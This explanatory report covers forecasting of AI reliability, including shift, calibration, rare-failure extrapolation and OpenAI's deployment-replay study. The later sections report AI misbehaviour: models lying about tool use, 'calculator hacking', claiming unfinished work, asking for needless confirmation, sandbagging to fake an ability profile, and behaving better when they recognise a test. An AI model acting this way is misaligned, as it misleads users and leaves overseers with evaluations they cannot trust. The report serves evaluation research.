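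The same researchers warn that a dishonest company could use the public scales to decide which questions its model should fail, giving the model a believable but false ability profile. A predictor trained on those results would underestimate the model.

An operator can guard against some blind spots by comparing the ratings of a new task with those in the record. If no past task demanded as much of both spatial reasoning and medical knowledge, for example, the operator can treat the forecast as a guess and send the task to a person. This does not work for a demand that none of the scales measures, because the task's ratings will look just like those of tasks the system has already done well.

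## What happens when the environment changes

Outside predictors and most of the other forecasting methods described so far rely on a record of past results. That record is a good guide only while the system keeps encountering similar situations. Distribution shift is a difference between the situations in which developers trained or tested a system and those it encounters in use. An operator can calculate the effect of some shifts in advance, but others make an old record misleading without any visible sign.

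### Three kinds of shift

In a covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes, but the correct answer for each input stays the same. A self-driving car may move from a dry region to a rainy one, where it must still recognize pedestrians. In a label shift, the frequency of outcomes changes. A disease may become more common while the scans of people who have it look the same. In a concept shift, the relation between inputs and outcomes changes, so the same input calls for a different answer. An email asking a company to pay a supplier through a new bank account, once routine, may now usually be fraud.

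Suppose a classifier that looks for obstacles on the road is right 95% of the time in clear weather and 60% of the time in fog. If 5% of its images are foggy, its accuracy is 0.95 × 95% + 0.05 × 60% = 93.25%. To forecast its accuracy in a region where half the images are foggy, the operator replaces the old frequencies with the new ones:

0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 60% = 77.5%

This method, called reweighting, gives the right answer if the classifier is as accurate as before in each kind of weather. If the operator also installs a new camera that lowers accuracy in fog to 40%, the true accuracy is 67.5%, but reweighting still gives 77.5% because the old results include no images from the new camera.

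The kind of shift can depend on what information the forecaster uses. The new camera produces different images of the same obstacles, so a forecaster who examines the pixels sees a covariate shift. For a forecaster who knows only the weather, the new camera changes the relation between weather and success.

Reweighting also needs enough old cases of each kind. A test of 1,000 images from the first region contains only about 50 foggy ones, so the 60% figure has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. The forecast for the foggy region has a standard error of about 3.5 points, compared with 0.8 for the original average. If the test contained no foggy images, reweighting would be impossible.

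A label shift can change what a system's answers mean. Suppose a program flags 90% of scans that show a tumour and 10% of those that don't. If half of a clinic's patients have tumours, 90% of the flagged patients have tumours. If the clinic starts screening the general public, of whom 1% have tumours, only about 8% of the flagged patients do. The clinic can calculate the new figure in advance if it knows how common tumours are in the general public and if tumours look the same in both groups.

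### Accuracy on the line

Operators often don't know which features of a new environment matter, so they can't reweight. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) looked for a simpler regularity. They trained more than 3,000 models and tested each on new examples from the same source as its training data and on examples from a different source. They plotted each model as a point, with its two accuracies as coordinates.

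One of the original datasets was CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, which was paired with CIFAR-10.2, a set other researchers had collected by a similar procedure. The 1,060 models tested on this pair lay almost exactly on a line, with an R² of 0.997, where 1 is a perfect fit. The line was the same for neural networks and much older methods, and for models trained briefly or at length. For satellite images, where the new pictures were taken several years later, R² was 0.984.

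The line has this form:

Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = a × Φ⁻¹(old accuracy) + b

The probit function Φ⁻¹ turns 50% into 0, 84% into about 1 and 97.7% into about 2. It stretches the ends of the scale, where a gain of one percentage point removes a larger share of the remaining errors. A later study estimated a = 0.768 and b = −0.287 for CIFAR-10.2. For a model with 95% accuracy on the old images, Φ⁻¹ is 1.645 and the right-hand side is 0.976, so we can predict that its accuracy will drop to about 84% on the new images.

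In other cases, the models did not all fall on one line. Miller and colleagues took models that look for tumours in tissue samples and tested them on samples from a hospital that was not in the training data. Models with 95% accuracy at the familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% at the new one. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove this variation. The pattern was also weak when the researchers added a certain kind of random noise to photographs. For photographs of wild animals, models first trained on a large general collection followed a different line from those that were not.

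Fitting the line requires labelled examples from the new environment. An operator who has those can measure a model's accuracy there directly, so the line is more useful for choosing between models. Where it holds, the model that is best on the old data is probably also best on the new data.

### Forecasting without labels

In *Agreement-on-the-Line*, Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) found a way to estimate the line from how often two models give the same answer, which can be measured without labels.

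1. Measure the accuracy of several neural networks on labelled data from the old environment.
2. For each pair of networks, measure how often they agree on the old data and on unlabelled data from the new environment.
3. Apply the probit to these agreement rates and fit a line from old agreement to new agreement.
4. If the fit is good, put each network's old accuracy into the same formula to forecast its new accuracy.

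The method works because the lines for agreement and accuracy usually have almost the same slope and intercept. Nobody had a theoretical reason to expect this, and it appears to hold only for neural networks. A more elaborate version also uses how often the particular network agrees with the others. The table gives the average error, in percentage points, of this version and of a leading alternative, which chooses a confidence threshold on the old data and counts how many new cases exceed it.

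| New data | Does accuracy follow a line? | Error from agreement | Error from confidence threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1, another imitation of CIFAR-10 | Yes | 1.11 | 1.21 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | Yes | 3.93 | 4.35 |
| Later satellite images | Yes | 1.30 | 1.53 |
| Tissue from another hospital | No | 5.47 | 11.93 |
| Animals at other camera sites | No | 4.95 | 12.12 |

The paper's introduction gives an error of at most 2% where the line holds, but its result for CIFAR-10.2 contradicts this. On that dataset, the agreement line has a slope of 0.839 and an intercept of −0.226, which differ noticeably from those of the accuracy line. For the model with 95% accuracy on the old images, the agreement line predicts about 88% instead of 84%.

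The method's main advantage is a built-in check on its forecasts, which the confidence threshold lacks. For the tissue samples, agreement did not follow a line either, so an operator would have known not to trust the forecast.

Modern systems often start from one large pre-trained model, which makes the method harder to use. Models fine-tuned from the same original tend to make the same mistakes, so they agree too often on new data and the forecast is too optimistic. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) fine-tuned copies of models such as GPT-2 and the image model CLIP. The lines for agreement and accuracy matched reliably only when each copy started with a different random final layer. On deliberately degraded photographs, the forecast's average error was 15% of the true accuracy with random final layers and 37% when the copies differed only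 in the order of their training data. The models tested are much smaller than today's leading ones.

A broader comparison, *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li et al., 2025), gives more reason for caution. It tested ten forecasting methods on 29 datasets with 1,444 models, and counted a method as effective on a dataset if its ranking of the models had a correlation above 0.7 with their actual ranking. Nine of the ten methods were effective on CIFAR-10 images with artificial defects such as blur. Nine were also effective on a dataset in which the backgrounds of photographs changed, probably because a new background mostly changes the inputs and leaves the relation between object and label intact.

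None of the methods worked on a set of portraits of blond men. The training data contained mostly blond women and dark-haired men, so models had learned to associate blond hair with women. They confidently labelled blond men as not blond, which misled the methods that rely on confidence. On chest X-rays of ill women, forecasts based on agreement had a rank correlation of −0.53, so they tended to rank the worse models higher. In a separate comparison of two network designs, most methods were less accurate for the larger network.

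### Groups that the average hides

A strong correlation between models' accuracy on old and new data can conceal a different pattern in part of the new data. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 1,800 models to tell whether a chest X-ray showed any abnormality. On X-rays from a new hospital system, the correlation between old and new accuracy was 0.86. The researchers then searched the new X-rays for a subset on which models with higher old accuracy did worse. They found one of 55,000 X-rays, 77% of the total, where the correlation was −0.60.

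An invented example shows how this is possible. Model A is right on 60% of new X-rays in every group. Model B, which was more accurate on the old data, is right on 58% of X-rays from a group that makes up 77% of patients and on 80% of the rest. Its overall accuracy is 63%, so it looks better than A although it is less accurate for most patients.

A search through enough cases can find an odd pattern by chance, so Salaudeen and colleagues tested the pattern on models they had not used in the search. On the cases that models most often got wrong, old and new accuracy were almost unrelated, so the cases behind the pattern were not simply the hardest ones. Models with better overall performance did worse on patients with certain conditions of the lining around the lungs. The hidden group ranged from 6% of a set of drawings to 77% of the X-rays.

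Researchers partly understand why the reversal occurs. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2025) shows that wrong labels combined with irrelevant features can be enough to destroy the usual pattern. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* argues that the pattern appears so often because popular tests leave out the shifts that would lower the accuracy of models that rely on misleading correlations. If so, the tests make accuracy after a shift look more predictable than it is in practice.

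### Accuracy estimates for language models

Token probabilities offer another way to estimate a language model's accuracy on unlabelled tasks. In *Entropy Sentinel*, Memoli Buffa and Del Corro (2026) measured how widely a model spread its probability over the 20 likeliest tokens at each step of an answer. They trained a small classifier to predict from this whether the answer was right, then averaged the classifier's predictions over a benchmark. They tested nine models with 3 to 20 billion weights on ten collections of mathematics and science problems.

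The error depended heavily on which examples were labelled. With training data from one easy and one very hard collection, the average error on the other eight collections was between 3 and 15 percentage points, depending on the model. With two collections of medium difficulty, it was between 9 and 19. An operator should therefore label some very easy and very hard cases as well as typical ones.

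The averages were often accurate even when the classifier could barely tell right answers from wrong ones, because its errors cancelled out. The method could therefore show an operator which kinds of task a model does badly, but not which answers to reject. When the researchers applied it to real conversations, scored by another AI model, the estimates followed the scores closely for only four of the nine models. An operator would have to check that the method works for a particular model before relying on it.

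### Confidence after a shift

A classifier can stay calibrated when the mix of inputs changes if its confidence estimates depend on the relevant feature. If the obstacle classifier outputs 95% confidence in clear weather and 60% in fog, it remains calibrated when fog becomes more common. A classifier that outputs 93.25% for every image is calibrated in the first region but overconfident by almost 16 points in the second. With the new camera, even the first classifier is overconfident by 20 points in fog.

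*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) reports the classic experiment on this. It compared several ways of estimating confidence on photographs with 16 kinds of distortion, each at five strengths. Calibration got worse as the distortion grew. Temperature scaling worked well on undistorted images, but its calibration error rose sharply on heavily distorted ones. Ensembles performed best under strong distortion, and five models gave most of the benefit.

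In a simpler test, Ovadia and colleagues showed pictures of letters to networks trained only to recognise digits. With most of the methods tested, the networks gave confident answers, although no answer could be right.

Research on language models has found similar problems. In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) trained more than 2,000 probes, small predictors that use a model's internal activations to estimate whether its answer is good. They scored each probe on how well it ordered answers from worst to best, where 1 is a perfect order and 0 is random. For short answers from Llama 3.1 8B, one of the best probes scored 0.63 when trained on the same kind of question, 0.46 when trained on a variety of other datasets, and 0.32 when trained on one dataset for a different task.

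The probability the model assigned to its own answer, which requires no training, scored 0.57 throughout. An operator who tested only on familiar questions would have chosen the probe, which was worse on unfamiliar ones. For long answers, the probe's score fell from 0.32 to 0.04, and the answer's probability was useless even on familiar tasks. The activations still contained information about correctness, since a probe trained on the new data could detect it. But the relation between activations and correctness had changed, so the pattern the old probe had learned no longer applied.

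Some recent methods transfer better. *CALIBER* (2026) trains a model on mathematics problems to state its confidence both before and after it reasons. On science and trivia questions, its calibration error was lower than that of the best method that asks for confidence only once, though still considerable. When *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) applied its correction from one group of languages to another, the calibration error was 0.08, compared with 0.14 for the model's token probabilities. But one version of the correction that worked well on familiar data did worse than uncorrected token probabilities on new mathematics problems.

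### Repairing the conformal guarantee

Conformal prediction guarantees that a set of possible answers contains the right one at least a chosen percentage of the time, such as 90%, but only if new cases come from the same population as the old ones. Suppose a hospital's sets contain the right diagnosis for 95% of its younger patients and 70% of its older ones. If 80% of patients are younger, the overall rate is 90%. If the hospital opens a clinic where 80% of patients are older, the rate there is 0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 70% = 75%.

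In 2019, Ryan Tibshirani and colleagues showed how to restore the guarantee after a covariate shift. Each calibration case gets a weight equal to its frequency in the new environment divided by its frequency in the old one. Here, each older patient has a weight of 0.8 / 0.2 = 4 and each younger patient 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. The hospital then raises the cutoff until it covers 90% of the total weight, with a small allowance for the new case. The sets become larger, and 90% of them contain the right diagnosis again.

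This repair assumes that the hospital knows the weights, that its old data include every kind of new patient, and that patients with the same features still have the same chance of each diagnosis. It would not help if the clinic's camera made the program less accurate. In practice the hospital has to estimate the weights. Only about 20 of the 99 calibration cases would be older patients, and those few cases would largely determine the cutoff.

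Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed a repair in 2021 that does not require knowledge of the shift. It adjusts the permitted error rate after every case:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

α is the target error rate, such as 0.1, and αₜ is the error rate used to choose the cutoff for case t. The value of errₜ is 1 if the set missed the right answer and 0 if it included it, and γ controls the size of the adjustment. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.01, a miss lowers αₜ by 0.009, which makes the next set larger or leaves it the same. A success raises αₜ by 0.001, so nine successes balance one miss.

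The share of misses is guaranteed to approach 10% over time, even if the environment changes constantly. Starting from αₜ = 0.1, it will be within 9.1 percentage points of 10% after 1,000 cases and within 0.91 points after 10,000. The guarantee doesn't apply to any single case. After a sudden change, the method could miss many answers in a row and make up for it later with sets too large to be useful. The method also needs the right answer after each case. This is realistic when forecasting tomorrow's electricity demand, but doctors may confirm a diagnosis only months later, if ever.

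### Why detection often comes late

The most direct way to detect a harmful shift is to check outcomes. Suppose a system's failure rate doubles from 1% to 2%. To have an 80% chance of noticing this, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, an operator has to check about 800 cases, which takes 40 days at 20 checks a day. If the rate doubles from 0.01% to 0.02%, the operator needs about 80,000 cases. Repeating the test every day would produce many false alarms unless the operator sets a stricter threshold, which delays detection.

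Checking takes time or money, so operators usually examine only a sample. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro note that even when another AI model does the checking, the cost rises with the number of answers, and that in practice most answers go unchecked. Some outcomes also take a long time to appear, and a bank may need years to find out whether its new borrowers repay their loans.

An operator can get an earlier warning by monitoring inputs, which doesn't require knowing the right answers. If the share of foggy images rises from 5% to 50%, about ten of the next 20 images will be foggy instead of one. But a monitor that records only the weather would miss a change of camera, and no monitor of inputs alone can detect a pure concept shift, because the inputs look the same as before. Inputs can also change a lot without affecting accuracy, as can happen when objects appear against new backgrounds.

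Consecutive inputs tend to resemble each other, which makes lasting changes harder to detect statistically. A single foggy morning can produce thousands of foggy images, and a test that treats them as independent may report a lasting change even though the fog will clear by noon. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, warn that this dependence undermines simple methods for detecting change in a data stream.

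### Updates, tools and formats

A company that builds on another company's model may face a shift even when its users and tasks stay the same, because the provider may change the model. Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4. On one set of programming problems, the share of answers that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%. The June version often added formatting marks around the program, which are helpful in a chat window but cause an error if software tries to run the whole answer. A product that relied on the old format would have stopped working, even if the model had not become worse at programming.

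Customers can reduce this risk by requesting a fixed version of a model, if the provider offers one, and by regularly repeating a set of test tasks. With 200 tasks and a success rate of 90%, the result has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, so the test would reveal a large drop but could easily miss a fall to 88%. Customers also have to repeat the tests when the provider withdraws the old version.

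The software around a model can change too. Pan and colleagues list changes to a tool's schema, which specifies the data the tool accepts and returns, and to the documents a system searches. If a payment tool starts to expect amounts in cents instead of dollars, an agent that continues to send dollars will pay a hundredth of each bill. Pan and colleagues also describe a maintenance assistant that finds an outdated procedure. The language model presents the procedure as current and a technician follows it, though no single part of the system seems to have failed. They argue that evidence of reliability expires when the model, documents or tools change, and that developers should then retest the affected parts.

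Rearranging a prompt can lower a model's accuracy even if the wording stays the same. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) tested five small language models on sorting news items by topic and film reviews by sentiment. Moving the instruction away from the text lowered every model's accuracy on both tasks, by 6 to 47 percentage points. The same change had no effect on two sets of reasoning problems, and larger models were not reliably more robust. A company that rearranges its prompts therefore cannot assume that old test results still apply.

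### Users and agents that change the conditions

Users change the tasks they give a system in response to its past behaviour. Suppose a model succeeds on 90% of routine tasks and 40% of hard ones, and 10% of the tasks people give it are hard. Its overall success rate is 85%. Users are impressed and give it more ambitious work until half of the tasks are hard. The success rate then falls to 65%, although the model is the same. An operator who tracks task difficulty can predict this drop by weighting the two success rates by the new mix of tasks.

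Hostile users are harder to predict because they look for weaknesses. A filter may stop 99% of harmful requests in a test, where the requests were written without knowledge of its weaknesses, but far fewer once people have shared a wording that gets past it.

Acting on a forecast can also change the data that later forecasts depend on. If the operator of a car fleet cancels every journey in fog, its records will contain no new results from fog, and it will not learn whether a software update has made those journeys safe unless it arranges separate tests.

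An agent changes its own environment as it works. It may edit files that it reads later, save notes for future tasks or alter its own permissions. Suppose a coding agent gets 99% of steps right while the code it is working on is sound, but 90% after its first mistake, because later steps build on the faulty code. If it never repairs its mistakes, it gets an average of 97% of steps right over a 50-step task and 92% over a 500-step task. A developer who tested single steps, each starting from sound code, would measure 99% and overestimate the agent's accuracy on both tasks.

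Some agents also retain what they learn, so past tasks change how they handle later ones. Pan and colleagues recommend that developers treat each lasting change a system makes to itself as a new version and test it again. This is demanding for a system that changes every day, and testers would need to know which changes to record.

### Staying capable with the wrong goal

The failures described so far mostly involve systems that become less competent after a shift. In goal misgeneralisation, a system remains competent but pursues a different goal from the one its developers intended. Both goals lead to the same behaviour in training, so the difference appears only when the environment changes.

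Lauro Langosco and colleagues showed this in 2022 with CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. They trained an agent by reinforcement learning and rewarded it for reaching the coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. They then moved the coin to random places. The agent still avoided obstacles skilfully, but it often ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level, because it had learned to go there instead of to the coin.

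No number of tests with the coin at the end of the level could have shown which goal the agent had learned, because an agent that seeks the coin would get the same score as one that seeks the end of the level. This is the underspecification that D'Amour and colleagues described. Putting the coin in a random place in a small share of the training levels made the error less common.

Someone who knows that the agent tends to run to the end can predict what it will do when the coin moves, even if a network trained to play a simple game has no real goal, only a habit of moving right. The experiment does not show how often larger systems learn the wrong goal, since the researchers deliberately chose a setting in which two goals coincided.

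A competent system with the wrong goal can do more damage than one that has stopped working. An agent that cannot use a company's new accounting software will probably produce errors that someone notices. A competent agent may use the software to hide a discrepancy if it has learned to make the accounts balance, when its developers wanted it to make them accurate. It would still pass a test of whether the accounts balance.

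## Forecasting misbehaviour before release

An agent with the wrong goal, or a model that misbehaves very rarely, can pass every test its developers think of. Before a release, developers therefore have to forecast failures they may never have seen. They can extrapolate from near misses in a small test, or imitate real use as closely as possible and count the failures.

### How much a clean test rules out

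Suppose a developer checks 100,000 answers from a new model and finds no failure. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean result from n independent answers is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate still compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

If a developer checks 100,000 answers and finds no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 in 100,000. A chatbot that answers 100 million messages a day could pass this test and still fail about 3,000 times a day. To lower that limit to one failure a day, the developer would have to check about 300 million answers, or three days of the chatbot's traffic, without finding a failure.

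The true rate could be far below the limit, or even 0. It could also exceed the limit if the test messages don't resemble real ones or the developer misses some failures. If an automatic grader catches only half of the failures, the limit doubles to 6 in 100,000.

### Extrapolating from near misses

A model that refuses a dangerous request may comply when it receives the same request again, because its responses vary randomly between runs. A single refusal doesn't show whether the chance of compliance was one in ten or one in a billion. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls this chance the query's elicitation probability and uses it to forecast failures that have not yet occurred in a test.

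1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of each test query. One way is to sample many answers and count the failures. A cheaper way is to pick one harmful answer and calculate its probability from the model's token probabilities.
2. Convert each p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p). The score is −2.6 for a probability of one in a million, −1.5 for one in 100 and 0.4 for one in two.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, ln(1/n) = aψₙ + b. Here ψₙ is the score that one query in n reaches or exceeds.
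4. Extend the line to a larger n by solving for ψₙ = −(ln n + b)/a, and convert the result back into a probability, pₙ = exp(−exp(−ψₙ)).

Because the line is straight, −ln pₙ shrinks by the same factor each time n grows tenfold. In the invented example below, the factor is 0.75. The developer measures the values in the first two rows in a test of 1,000 queries and forecasts the other two.

| Number of queries (n) | −ln pₙ | Elicitation probability of the riskiest query |
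|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12 | 1 in 163,000 |
| 1,000 | 9 | 1 in 8,100 |
| 10,000 | 6.75 | 1 in 850 |
| 100,000 | 5.06 | 1 in 160 |

Extending the line magnifies small errors, as it does with scaling laws for loss. If the developer had measured 8.5 instead of 9 in the second row, the last forecast would be 1 in 71.

The line comes from extreme value theory, the statistical study of the largest values in big samples. Under fairly general conditions, these values follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume one of them, the Gumbel distribution, and give reasons to expect it, but a particular model and set of queries might not fit it.

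The method can forecast the riskiest query, the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds some threshold, or the aggregate risk, which is the chance of at least one failure when the model answers every query once:

aggregate risk = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

Aggregate risk can be high even if each query is very unlikely to cause a failure. With 100,000 queries that each have an independent 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a failure, the chance of at least one failure is about 63%.

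### How far the extrapolation worked

For their main experiments, the researchers had a Claude model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They based their forecasts on 100 to 1,000 queries and checked them against 10,000 to 90,000, or up to 500,000 for aggregate risk. In another experiment, they varied the opening instructions that tell a model what role to play and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere.

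The table gives the average error in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was too high or too low by a factor of ten. The comparison method fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of fitting a line to the highest ones.

| Forecast | Error from the highest scores | Error from all scores |
|---|---|---|
| Riskiest query about a dangerous substance | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of such queries above a threshold | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.31 to 4.04 |
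| Aggregate risk, from 1,000 queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Riskiest role, where no role in the test made the bad choice likelier than not | 0.19 | 0.28 |

An error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of 50. Forecasts for the riskiest query were within a factor of ten 72% of the time, so some of the others must have been wrong by a factor of thousands. Underestimating the risk is the worse mistake for safety, and the method did so in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the bell curve.

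Most of these results concern the probability of one specific harmful answer, but a model can give the same dangerous information in many wordings. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for a keyword that indicated useful instructions. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether any query would produce such an answer more than half the time.

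The method's most important assumption is that the test queries and the real ones come from the same source. An attacker who learns from each refusal and rewrites the request breaks this assumption. The test must also be large enough for its ten highest scores to represent the extreme cases. A popular chatbot receives far more than 500,000 queries, and nobody has checked whether the linear trend continues at that scale. The method is therefore better at showing that a test with no failures gives false reassurance than at estimating a precise failure rate.

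### Replaying real conversations

Developers of a widely used chatbot have a more direct source of information, the conversations people had with the previous model. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, June 2026) describes how OpenAI uses these conversations to simulate a model's release beforehand.

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations and cut each one off after a message from the user.
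2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Run an automated audit of the replies to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Have another model grade each reply for each known kind of misbehaviour. The share of bad replies is the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same graders to real conversations with the new model and compare.

This avoids the need to invent test questions. A set of deliberately difficult prompts can show that a model sometimes gives harmful answers, but not how often ordinary users will see them.

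The researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, from August 2025 to March 2026. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven concern harmful content or harm to vulnerable users, such as harassment or encouragement of delusions. The other nine are forms of misalignment, such as inventing tool results or claiming to have completed unfinished work.

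The sample omits some of the riskiest uses. It contains only ChatGPT conversations with the versions that reason before answering, from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It excludes temporary chats, conversations with attached files, business accounts, OpenAI's own employees, the coding agent Codex, and software that other companies build on the models. Someone planning a crime might well choose a temporary chat, so rates across all of OpenAI's products could differ from the measured ones.

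### How accurate the forecasts were

Developers often want to know first whether a problem will get better or worse. The researchers looked at harmful content whose real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. Replay correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 cases (92%). Forecasts based on OpenAI's collection of hard prompts, which had made earlier models misbehave, were right in 7 (54%).

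These cases come from three releases, and replay's advantage over the hard prompts comes from five of the cases. Three of those five concern extremist content, which the hard prompts did not elicit from any of the models, so they could not indicate a change. When small changes are included, replay was right in 20 of 27 cases and the hard prompts in 16.

Replay also estimates how often each behaviour will occur. Across 60 forecasts, covering 20 behaviours in each of three releases, the correlation between forecast and real rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Much of this correlation arises because some behaviours are a hundred times as common as others, whichever model people use. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for replay and 0.87 for assuming that rates had not changed since GPT-5.2. The median error was a factor of about 1.5 for both.

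One of the hypotheses the researchers had registered in advance was that replay would beat the assumption of unchanged rates, but it did not. They submitted a first set of forecasts on March 6, 2026, before OpenAI released GPT-5.4. After the release they made the simulation more realistic, and on April 20 they froze new forecasts before seeing the real rates. They later found two mistakes in the figures used for comparison, and correcting them made replay look worse. The table gives the p-value at each stage, which is the probability of a result at least as favourable to replay if replay were no better than the alternative.

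| Stage | Compared with unchanged rates | Compared with hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts made before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| New forecasts, real rates still unseen | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| After correcting the comparison figures | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The p-value for the last comparison with hard prompts is just below the usual threshold of 0.05, but Williams and colleagues say the result should not count as confirmation, because they made the corrections after seeing the results. The forecasts that OpenAI had before the release were not significantly better than either alternative.

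OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary for a wider audience, emphasises behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. For GPT-5.4, replay predicted the new rate more accurately than assuming no change in 8 of these 11 cases, but in only 3 of the other 9. Large changes matter most to a developer, but nobody knows before a release which rates will change that much. Choosing the cases afterwards also favours replay, because assuming no change is bound to do badly when the change is large.

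Individual behaviours show how uneven the forecasts were. The rates below are per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | Real rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Real rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Presenting made-up facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
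| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Replay correctly predicted that lying about tools would triple, which no one could have predicted from the old rate. But it was off by a factor of 21 on calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had done a search. Replay predicted a large fall, so a developer who relied on it would have thought the problem was nearly solved, but the rate more than tripled.

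### Why some forecasts failed

A replay may differ from real use because people start different conversations with the new model, or because the simulated setting doesn't work like the real product. To separate these errors, Williams and colleagues waited until GPT-5.4 was in use and then replayed conversations that people had started with GPT-5.4 itself. Apart from chance, any difference between the rate of misbehaviour in this replay and the rate in real use must come from the simulated setting. The difference between the rates in the GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 conversation replays shows the effect of the change in what people asked.

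The largest errors came mainly from the simulated setting. With a perfect simulation, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was software that ran the model differently from the real product, a problem they have since fixed. But they diagnosed it after seeing the results, and only forecasts for later models can show whether the fix reduces the errors.

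Conversations also change during the life of a single model. The rate of a typical behaviour varied more from week to week under one model than between that model and the next. OpenAI sometimes updates a model's instructions after release, which could account for part of the variation. The researchers sampled conversations from a long period, but now think the most recent ones would give better forecasts.

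The audit for unknown problems has been tested less. It detects calculator hacking, which first appeared with GPT-5.1, when researchers replay older conversations with that model, but they ran this check already knowing what had gone wrong. The audit found no new kind of misbehaviour in about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations. The researchers calculate that this rules out new kinds that occur in more than about 1 in 35,000 replies. This limit is much higher than 3 in 700,000 because they assume that the audit reliably detects a behaviour only after it has appeared ten times, and they allow for up to ten new kinds.

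### Simulating tools and using public conversations

Replay is harder for agents. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls, and the files and websites it used last month may have changed. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to forecast.

Williams and colleagues therefore had GPT-5.4 simulate the tools. It received the original run, a copy of the program's files from the same date, a database of past tool results, and read-only access to network services. They tried this on about 120,000 runs by OpenAI employees using Codex. Another copy of GPT-5.4 then had to pick the real run over the simulated one. Without the extra information, it chose the simulated run 11.6% of the time. With all of it, the rate was 49.5%, close to the 50% expected if the two were indistinguishable.

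That result has a weakness, since the same model produced the tool results and judged them, and it may not notice its own typical mistakes. A better sign is that replaying GPT-5.4's runs with GPT-5.4 gave rates of misalignment close to the real ones. The replay also forecast that GPT-5.5 would be more misaligned in most categories. OpenAI has since applied the method to a newer model, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a section on forecasts from internal coding runs. (A system card is a developer's report on a model and its safety tests.)

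Outside researchers usually cannot see private conversations, so the team also tried WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. They replayed 100,000 of them with each of three models. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's recent data. In 63.9% of comparisons between two models, the WildChat results correctly predicted which would misbehave more, compared with 50% for guessing.

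Outsiders also cannot read the model's private reasoning, which the graders used to detect misalignment. Without it, the average error on those behaviours rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, though the difference could be due to chance. An independent auditor can therefore roughly estimate which problems are common, but would struggle to check a company's claim that a rate had fallen by a third.

### When a model recognises a test

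A forecast from tests assumes that a model behaves the same way in tests and in use. This may fail if the model can tell them apart. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of cases that it takes to be real and in 2% of those it takes to be tests. It recognises 90% of test cases and mistakes 5% of real cases for tests. The rates are then

in the test: 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 10% = 2.8%

in use: 0.05 × 2% + 0.95 × 10% = 9.6%

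Running more tests of the same kind would only measure the 2.8% more precisely.

Williams and colleagues measured GPT-5.2's evaluation awareness in three ways. They asked a separate copy of the model whether each conversation was a test. They searched the original model's reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test. They also looked for metagaming, which is any reasoning about how the model is being graded or overseen.

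| Source of conversations | Called a test when asked | Alignment test mentioned in reasoning | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replay | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming (secretly working against the developer) | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking (getting a high score by unintended means) | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |

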